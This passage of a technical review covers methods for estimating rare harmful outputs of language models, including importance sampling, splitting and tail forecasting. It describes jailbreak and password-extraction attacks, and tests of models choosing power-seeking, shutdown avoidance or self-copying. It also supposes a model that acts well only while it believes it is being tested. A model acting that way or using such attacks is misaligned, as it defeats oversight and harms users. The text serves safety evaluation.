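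The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a single sample size, whatever the problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, even if the estimate is poor. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but they also give a practical example in which the estimated error stayed fairly small, and misleading, for up to a million draws. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, but show that this can fail too.

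A partial safeguard is to take some of the draws from the original distribution, f, which Hesterberg (1995) calls a *defensive mixture* in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a tenth of the draws come from f, then g(x) is at least f(x)/10 everywhere and no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this cuts the draws needed for a 10% error from 64 million to about 7 million, which is still seven times as many as plain sampling requires. Mixing also does little to find new routes, since a run of 1,000 draws would still miss route B 99% of the time.

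The bound is also much weaker when the tester mixes the two models at every word instead of choosing one model for each whole response. With equal shares, each word can double the weight, so the bound after 100 words is 2¹⁰⁰. Mixing at every word is one of Angell and colleagues' techniques.

A better remedy is to use a proposal that covers every known route to failure. Balsubramani's estimates stayed within 2% of the exact value once the proposal covered all four routes. Red-teaming can find routes, but it can't show that it has found them all. Arief and colleagues don't need a complete list because they estimate an upper bound. They train a classifier to enclose the whole failure region, then measure the probability of everything inside the boundary. The guarantee assumes that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is plausible for a car that brakes too late, but it's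 hard to see what the equivalent would be for sentences.

Plain sampling can also show that an estimate leaves out a large part of p, and this takes fewer draws than measuring p precisely. If the tester in the example took 100,000 plain draws, about 10 harmful responses would appear, compared with the 2 expected from the estimate. For a probability of one in a billion, even this check would take too many draws to be practical.

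### Multilevel splitting

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when the proposal is too far from the target for the available sample, the tester can take more draws or move from one to the other in stages. Multilevel splitting always works in stages. According to Cérou and Guyader, it dates from the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

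Splitting requires a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to the rare event. The probability of the event is the chance that an outcome's score passes a first level, times the chance that it passes a second level given that it passed the first, and so on up to the event itself. The steps below use 1,000 samples per level.

1. Draw 1,000 samples from the original distribution and score them.
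2. Set the next level so that the top 100 pass it, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 samples again.
4. Make a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it back below the level. A standard rule for accepting or rejecting the other changes (*Markov chain Monte Carlo*) keeps the samples in the proportions that the original distribution has above that level.
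5. Return to step 2 and continue until the level reaches the event, then multiply together the shares that survived.

Six levels, each with a survival rate of 1/10, give an estimate of one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, each estimated share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six variances roughly add up to 0.054, which is a relative error of about 23%. If every copy is changed 100 times after each of the first five levels, splitting takes about 500,000 evaluations in total. Plain sampling would need about 18 million draws for the same relative error.

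Cérou and Guyader show that equal survival rates are the best choice. They prove that, in large samples, setting the levels during the run gives an estimate as precise as knowing the best levels beforehand. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove that the estimate is unbiased if the replacement samples are exact, independent draws from above the level.

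The 23% figure assumes perfect mixing, meaning that the changes make each copy independent of its parent and of the other copies. In practice, copies of the same survivor tend to stay similar, so 1,000 samples may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that splitting remains efficient when mixing is imperfect.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a family of methods that includes splitting. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply it to text as it is being generated. The program keeps many partial responses and adds a word to each. It then weights each response using a score for how promising it looks, copies those with high weights and drops many of those with low ones. The product of the average weights at each step estimates the probability of the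 target behaviour. This estimate is unbiased whatever intermediate scores the program uses, as long as the final step applies the true test for that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues show that the ideal score for a partial response is the probability that it will end in the target behaviour. Because computing this score is as hard as the original problem, they train a model to approximate it.

### When the score leads elsewhere

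Splitting doesn't help if the score is unrelated to the event. Suppose a tester scores responses by length, and length is unrelated to harm. After six levels, the samples are in the longest millionth of responses, but harmful responses are as rare among them as they were at the start. The tester will probably find none in the final step, and the estimate will then be zero.

A score that works for only some routes is more dangerous, because the result looks reasonable. The model described earlier produces harm 2 times in 100,000 by route A and 8 times by route B. Suppose route A has intermediate stages, from a vague hint to full instructions, and the score rises steadily through them. Route B has none, because the story scores low until it contains the full instructions. Small changes can't turn a route A response into a route B response without passing through low-scoring responses, which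 the method rejects.

Route B then affects the estimate only if one of the first 1,000 draws takes it, which has a chance of about 8%. In the other 92% of runs, the samples follow route A through the levels and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000. When one of the first draws does take route B, it passes every level and is copied repeatedly, and the estimate is around 100 in 100,000. As before, the average over all runs is correct, but most runs give an estimate that is too low by a factor of five.

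### Reaching the event instead of extrapolating to it

Importance sampling and splitting don't assume a shape for the tail, so they don't require estimating the shape parameter ξ. A person can also read every harmful output in the estimate and check the grader's judgments.

However, these methods require the tester to produce the event. An importance sampling estimate with no harmful draws is zero, whereas extreme value theory can give a figure for elicitation probabilities higher than any in the sample. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest outputs when the search is over inputs. Extrapolation can give an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on the fitted ξ, while a route to the event that the tester hasn't found nearly always makes the sampling estimate too low.

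Importance sampling also requires more access to the model. An outside evaluator who can only send queries and read replies can't calculate the weights, but can still estimate elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling and extrapolate from the largest ones.

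## Experiments that forecast worst cases from small query sets

Jones and colleagues tried this kind of extrapolation on language models in early 2025. They measured elicitation probabilities for up to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands of other queries, and then measured those too. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same method to prompts from real users in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). For two of the eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100 at some deployment sizes.

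### The Gumbel-tail method

The *Gumbel-tail method* first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, and using it rules out forecasts above 1. The method then assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which is the Gumbel case in the theorem on maxima. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm should fall along a straight line in the tail:

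log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative. To find a and b, the tester ranks the m evaluation queries, takes the ten highest scores, and treats the i-th highest as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed. Ordinary least squares then fits the line to those ten points. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting log(1/n) = aQ + b gives

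Q = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A real fit would use ten points, but two are enough to determine a line. The two probability thresholds have scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For 10,000 queries, Q is about −1.81 and the forecast is about 0.002. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is about 0.017.

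The same forecast is easier to follow in terms of −log p, which is 13.8 for the 1-in-100 query and 9.2 for the 1-in-1,000 query, a third lower. Extending the straight line lowers −log p by another third for every tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. At a billion queries, the forecast probability is about 0.45. Extrapolating this far makes the forecast sensitive to small changes in the data. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.039, more than twice as high.

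Jones and colleagues expect a straight line by analogy with training. A language model's average −log p on test text tends to fall as a power of the computation used to train it. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of n, which would give a straight line in ψ. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it. In effect, the method sets the shape parameter ξ to zero on the ψ scale instead of estimating it. This avoids the wide error range of an estimate from ten points, but the forecast will be biased if the true value isn't zero.

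### Tests on synthetic queries

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous biological and chemical agents. For each question, a model that hadn't been trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues removed any query that contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

Measuring the chance of every possible harmful reply would have required a huge number of samples, so the experiments used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the answer. This can be calculated from the model's next-word probabilities without sampling. However, the proxy omits every other way of giving the same information, so it can be far below the true probability of eliciting it.

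Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues also made forecasts with a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data. The table gives the average absolute error in log p, or in the log of the quantity forecast, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
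|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 (5 times) | 2.4 (11 times) |
| Share of queries above a high probability | 0.8 (2 times) | 3.7 (39 times) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (4 times) | 2.5 (12 times) |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 (1.06 times) | 0.12 (1.13 times) |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 1.0 (3 times) | 4.1 (60 times) |

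For the harmful sentence, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, but for safety it is better to overestimate.

The typical Gumbel-tail error fell from a factor of about 7.5 with 100 evaluation queries to about 3.8 with 1,000, while the log-normal forecasts barely improved. Jones and colleagues suspect the Gumbel-tail forecasts improved because the ten highest scores from a larger sample are more likely to lie in the extreme tail. The ten highest out of 100 are a tenth of the sample, so it would be surprising if they were all in the extreme tail.

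The second row of the table concerns *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. The proxy in this test was the probability of the answer's key word, which is higher than that of a whole sentence. Jones and colleagues scored only the cases in which fewer than one query in m passed the threshold, so an evaluation set would contain less than one such query on average. The log-normal method did very badly here because a modest error in the height of the tail leads to a large error in how many queries pass a fixed threshold. Its errors grew as the evaluation set got larger.

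The aggregate risk experiments simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool. The chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. An attacker could therefore get a harmful output by asking in many different ways, without finding a query that reliably works.

A smaller experiment sampled complete responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of using the fixed sentence. It used 10,000 queries for each question, with 100 or 500 responses per query, and counted a response as harmful if it contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically within about 20% of the measured value. Assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would stay the highest gave a typical error of about 60%. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment,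 the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These results are closer to what a developer needs, but the longest forecast covered only 10,000 queries and the probabilities were already high.

The last two rows of the table come from a test without attackers. Jones and colleagues had a model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in various jobs, then gave each assistant questions with two options. One option involved the assistant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail method's advantage shrank when no evaluation prompt made that option more likely than not. Its average error in the probability was then 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal method. When they combined answers to ten questions into one score, the log-normal method did about as well as the Gumbel-tail method. A model's choice between two given options may also poorly predict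 what it would do in open-ended work.

All these queries were synthetic, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same generator. In the worst-query tests, the deployment set was at most 900 times as large as the evaluation set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, about twice the longest range tested, and the experiments don't show that the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues argue, however, that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The forecasts also had no error ranges, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

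### Errors on a straight tail and on real prompts

According to Schwarzer and Niekum, a forecast is accurate only if the tail stays straight out to the deployment size and the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment.

Even when both hold, a line fitted to ten points has some error. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. The true fraction varies from sample to sample, and on a log scale it averages about one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast with the number of queries, and the forecast tends to be too high. On the tail in the worked example, a forecast from 1,000 queries to 10,000 would typically be about twice the highest probability found. This bias probably explains some of the overestimates in the earlier experiments. Assigning slightly different fractions to the ten scores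 would remove the average bias but not the random error.

To test the method on natural data, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

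Those figures somewhat overstate the problem. The evaluation sets had only 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest set in the original experiments, so the line was fitted to nearly a quarter of the sample. Picking each model's worst deployment size also selects for large errors. The first word of a reply poorly predicts whether the whole reply is harmful.

In another test, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score on a broader set of flagged conversations, always forecasting for ten times as many prompts as they had measured. The average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Forecasts of reply length and of an automatic toxicity rating were also too high on average. One possible reason is that these scores approach a ceiling, so the real tail levels off while the forecast line keeps rising, but further checks were inconclusive.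 A safety margin chosen from one behaviour and one sample size could therefore be wrong for others.

### Kinds of query that the test never sees

The more serious failure happens when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick and has an elicitation probability of 0.5. The other queries follow the straight tail in the worked example.

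The chance that at least one of these queries appears among n random queries is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ, which is about 2% for a test of 1,000 queries and about 86% for a deployment of 100,000. So there is an 85% chance that the trick appears in the deployment but not in the test. In that case, the line forecasts a highest probability of about 0.017, while the real one is 0.5, nearly 30 times as high.

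Checking the fit wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ten highest scores in the test all come from ordinary queries and may lie on a perfectly straight line. As with the missed route in importance sampling, queries that use the trick are missing from the data, so they don't affect any calculation made from it. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 150,000 queries, more than the whole deployment, for a 95% chance of including even one that used the trick. In the 2% of tests that do include one, the trick appears to be at least 50 times as common as it really is.

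Schwarzer and Niekum tested how well worst cases can be forecast when the evaluation set is likely to miss a rare kind of prompt. They put a secret password in a small model's system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's next word would be the password. Most prompts were moderately persuasive requests, but about 0.3% ended in text that an optimisation program had tuned to break the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast was typically wrong by a factor of nearly 60. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment set only the other kinds, the typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

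That second version involves a change of query distribution, but the effect is the same. The line doesn't account for a group that is missing from the test, whether the group was too rare to appear or didn't exist yet. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query distributions can be as close as you like on standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases at a large enough deployment. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast just by showing that test queries resemble real traffic on average.

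A limit on how much the tail itself can change would be more useful. If queries at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the tester can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, that would raise the forecast for 10,000 queries from 0.002 to 0.017. The factor of ten is hard to justify, especially when attackers adapt to the model.

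### Splitting paraphrases at random

Angell and colleagues also report a forecast for unseen queries, but the design of their test avoids this difficulty. They started with 309 harmful requests, had a model write 25 paraphrases of each, and used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of each of the 7,725 paraphrases. They then randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a deployment set.

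The forecast is the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. The exact formula for the largest of n draws gives this chance as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with elicitation probabilities at or below τ. The forecasts agreed well with results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

With this split, each original request has an average of seven or eight paraphrases in the evaluation set, and the chance that any of the 309 requests has none is only about 4%. The deployment queries are therefore new wordings of requests that the evaluation set already covers, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the forecast would be for new kinds of requests. Putting all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder and more informative.

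The forecast also does not extrapolate. Angell and colleagues discuss extreme value theory but use the observed distribution without fitting a tail to it. If τ is above every value in the evaluation set, the observed share at or below τ is 1, so the forecast is zero however large n is. This mattered little in their test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, but it would matter a great deal for a million queries.

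The experiment still shows that a forecast can use elicitation probabilities for complete harmful responses, without the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on. Parulekar and Liu similarly suggest that their estimates of rare events could be inputs to the Gumbel-tail method. Better inputs would reduce errors from crude proxies, but they can't make up for a group of queries missing from the evaluation set.

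### Searching, retraining and monitoring

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a deliberate search might find such a group but wouldn't show how common it is. Jones and colleagues add that some of the failures a search finds may be too rare ever to occur in use.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. Their training program repeatedly splits a collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, draws the line from the small set, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap between the line and the highest scores in the large set. A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so the program blocks adjustments that raise a prompt's score. In an early version without this block, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11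 to more than 0.5.

In the password experiment, the full method reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2 on passwords not used in training. It also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. Training the model only to keep the password secret lowered the risk by about as much but left a much larger forecast error. In a second experiment, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the method improved the forecast no more than ordinary training for a higher score did.

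The results on real prompts were weaker. The first attempt, on the toxic WildChat prompts, ruined the models, and most of the replies Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left the models able to answer normally and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It cut the overall squared error by a factor of 3.2, so typical errors, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by a little under half.

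The training needs scores for a deployment-sized collection of prompts, so it would suit a developer who must make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of prompt that were in the training collection. An attack that nobody thought to include could still be far above the line.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, refit the line as queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk passes a set limit. The data would include new kinds of query, but only after users started sending them.

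## Experiments that estimate how often rare inputs cause a failure

A tester can estimate the share of all queries that cause a failure, rather than forecast the worst query. This is simplest when the model always picks its most probable next word, because the same query then always gets the same reply and only the choice of query is random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the first controlled comparison of methods for this problem.

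### Four methods on small models

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits, random English words and scraps of Python code ending in a colon. They drew each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an input independently, which makes the exact probability of any input easy to calculate. The target behaviour was a harmless one, in which the model outputs one particular token out of about 48,000 as its next token.

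The brute-force estimates came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. Each method then had to estimate the probabilities of 256 tokens, picked at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that much computation, plain sampling would produce a one-in-100,000 token at least once in about half of attempts, and a one-in-a-billion token in about one attempt in 15,000.

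Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Both favour inputs that raise the target token's *logit*, the score from which the model calculates that token's probability. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* keeps the positions independent but changes how often each token appears in each position:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s/T)

Here, s is roughly how much that token in that position raises the target's logit on average, and T controls the strength of the change. If T is 1 and a token raises the logit by 2, the token becomes about seven times as common before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The method misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the logit rises only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks useful on average.

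*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* replaces s with the target's logit for the whole input, so it can favour combinations of tokens. It can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted its method of proposing changes from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

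The other two methods extrapolate from *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally, so they don't need an input that produces the target token. *Gaussian Logit Difference* records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each random input. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the chance that the gap is zero or less.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits each activation from just before the model's final step into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. If the parts are also independent, any first part can occur with any second part, so n real activations provide n² combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token. With 65,536 activations there are 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the number of inputs in the brute-force estimate.

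The extrapolation depends on the parts being independent. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is that high on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the probability of the token appearing is one in a million. But two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach their extremes together, so the true probability could be as high as one in 1,000.

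Judging the results required an unusual score. If a method gives zero for a one-in-a-billion event, its squared error is only 10⁻¹⁸, so a method that always gave zero would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

The loss is 0 for a correct estimate and infinite for an estimate of 0. The methods often gave estimates of 0, so Wu and Hilton first converted each estimate x to axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to make the loss small.

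After this conversion, both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference did barely better than using the best single estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the independent-token method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, which ARC attributes to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied a fair amount between input distributions.

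### The case for extrapolating from activations

ARC is still more interested in extrapolating from activations, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure, as in the earlier SHA-256 example.

A more worrying case is a model that behaves well in testing and checks its inputs for signs that testing is over. ARC suggests choosing an input distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model could receive in real use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it. Catastrophic inputs could be far too rare for a search to find one.

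Developers could also try to make a model safer by training it to lower its estimated failure rate, and the effect would depend on the estimation method. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially the existing technique of *adversarial training*. Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any way of searching for bad inputs, so ARC hopes it could reduce failures that red teams can't find. But training could also lower the estimate by breaking the method's assumptions, leaving the true rate unchanged. ARC's longer-term plan therefore depends on an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

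ARC has since moved to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's activations, along with some measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. It starts from the known input distribution and works through the layers in order, without running the network on any input.

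ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N plain samples, this method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. So far, the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make complicated departures from the normal distribution much more important, and the method doesn't yet track them.

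### How the score changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu object to the conversion that Wu and Hilton applied before scoring, because choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a tester estimating a real rare failure doesn't have. The conversion can also hide consistent errors. If all of a method's estimates were ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 would correct them, and the errors wouldn't worsen the method's score.

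Their alternative score adds a small constant that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A parameter, α, sets how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Without the added constant, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives equal losses for errors in either direction.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 2 | Loss at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
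| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 16 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16 |

Parulekar and Liu used this score to compare the earlier methods with a new one, multilevel splitting applied to activations. Splitting relies on small random changes, which are hard to make to text but easy to make to activations. The new method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then moves through the levels until the target's logit exceeds all others.

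This does not require knowing the probability of each input, but it may reach some activations that no text could produce. Errors in the fitted tail also cause errors in the estimate. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tail.

At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and without Wu and Hilton's conversion they lost their lead over Quadratic Logit Decomposition on at least the two-layer model.

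The right score depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. At α = 1.5, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in 10 million, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. At α = 2, it is about one in 2 million, the ordinary average. A developer who wants to predict the number of failures needs the ordinary average, and so has a reason to prefer α = 2 even without being especially cautious.

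The brute-force answers are uncertain at the lowest probabilities. A one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. This is small compared with the methods' errors, which had a spread across tokens of 0.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of four) to 3.1. Parulekar and Liu haven't tested whether the pattern of errors is the same in models of modern size.

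### Failures concentrated on single values

Kim and colleagues studied a more natural failure, wrong answers to school maths problems. They used nine problem templates, each with about 100,000 variants that differed in names and numbers, and tested three relatively small models. For each variant, they sampled several answers, took a majority vote, and counted a failure if the winning answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

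Many of the failures involved a single value. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of them, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a sugar-and-water problem, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't require.

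This concentration makes importance sampling effective. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to draw more often, and matched the precision of plain sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. The 156-fold gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per variant. With four votes, there was almost no gain for the same model and template. Across the 17 model-template pairs with results at the largest number of votes, the median gain was about 4.6-fold in the runs where a tenth of the draws came from the original distribution.

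These gains are somewhat optimistic, because a tester who didn't already know the answer couldn't choose settings the way Kim and colleagues did. They used the best combination of sample sizes for each pair, and considered only settings whose error ranges contained the brute-force answer about as often as they should.

The estimates separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as nearly equal. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b had a failure rate of 0.0254% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had a failure rate of 0.0614%, so both were more than 99.9% reliable. But most users receive one answer, without a vote. Even with four votes, Qwen's failure rate on the same template was 0.15%, so its reliability was below 99.9%.

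The "five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured by importance sampling was 0.017%. They excluded nine of the 27 model-template pairs because no failures appeared in about 100,000 variants. For these pairs, they give an upper bound of 0.00053%, based on a million draws without a failure. The draws reuse stored answers, so they provide less information than a million new tests would. The only results below 0.001% are therefore upper bounds from tests where the cross-entropy method had no failures to learn from.

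### Very long replies from constructed prompts

In September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced RareTrap, a form of splitting for outside testers, who often see only a model's replies. RareTrap starts with 200 normally distributed random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using a small open model's *embeddings*, which represent each token as a point in space. Small changes to the numbers lead to related prompts, so splitting can move gradually from prompts with fairly long replies to prompts with extremely long ones. The main target behaviour was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes money and computing power. A second test measured repetition.

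The researchers tested ten open models and two commercial ones. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high setting, did so on about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate for Claude used 3,700 replies, and plain sampling would have found about one failure in that many. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the model returned no visible text.

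The results depended heavily on which small model supplied the embeddings. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong replies to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings. The researchers intend their figures for comparing models on a common set of prompts, and warn that they are not estimates of how often such replies occur in deployment.

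In four comparisons with plain sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs always fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered. Length is also unusually easy to score, since every reply has a length and a program can count tokens. Scoring how close a refusal came to being instructions for a weapon is much harder.

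### The effect of the input distribution

These experiments all specify their input distributions exactly, whether as independent tokens, equally likely maths problems or prompts built from random numbers. This gives each probability a precise meaning and lets other researchers check it. In real use, the input distribution isn't known exactly, and the failure rate can change greatly with the mix of queries.

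The juggling problem shows how large the effect can be. It has 31 possible fractions for the blue balls, so 2/7 should appear in about 3% of variants, yet it accounts for 82% of the failures. The failure rate for variants with 2/7 is therefore about 25 times the average. If users never asked about 2/7, the overall rate would fall to about a fifth of its current value. Importance sampling is efficient when failures are concentrated in a few inputs, but its estimate is then also sensitive to small changes in what people ask.

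*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the unknown part of the distribution explicit by defining a population of users in which a stated share are attackers. It estimates the chance of a successful jailbreak using splitting, with a score based on the activations of a safety model, and corrects the estimate using labelled examples from the same population. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

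For a real product, the share of attackers is usually unknown. If only attackers cause violations, a tenfold error in that share produces a tenfold error in the estimated rate. The rate also depends on the attackers' methods, because attackers who use a new jailbreak could succeed much more often than those in the experiment.

ARC suggests defining the input distribution as the output of a second language model. The inputs could then be more realistic, and the probability of each could still be calculated. However, if a developer trained that second model on past queries, the estimate would still apply to an imitation of real use, and the imitation would probably assign too little probability to new kinds of attack.

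## Experiments that estimate rare responses to a fixed query

When the query is fixed, the unknown input distribution no longer matters, and the only randomness left is in the model's replies. The quantity to estimate is then the query's elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues measured it for five open models with safety training, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without adding jailbreaks.

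### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first generated one response to each request by always taking the model's most probable next word. They then randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request. A grader scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one answer | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
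|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with an elicitation probability of 7 in 100,000 has an even chance of drawing at least one harmful response in 10,000. Very roughly, three-quarters of the requests therefore have at least that probability with Llama-3.1-8B, although nearly all of them look safe when tested with one response each. Grader mistakes may inflate the counts, since a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would give most requests at least one apparent harmful response.

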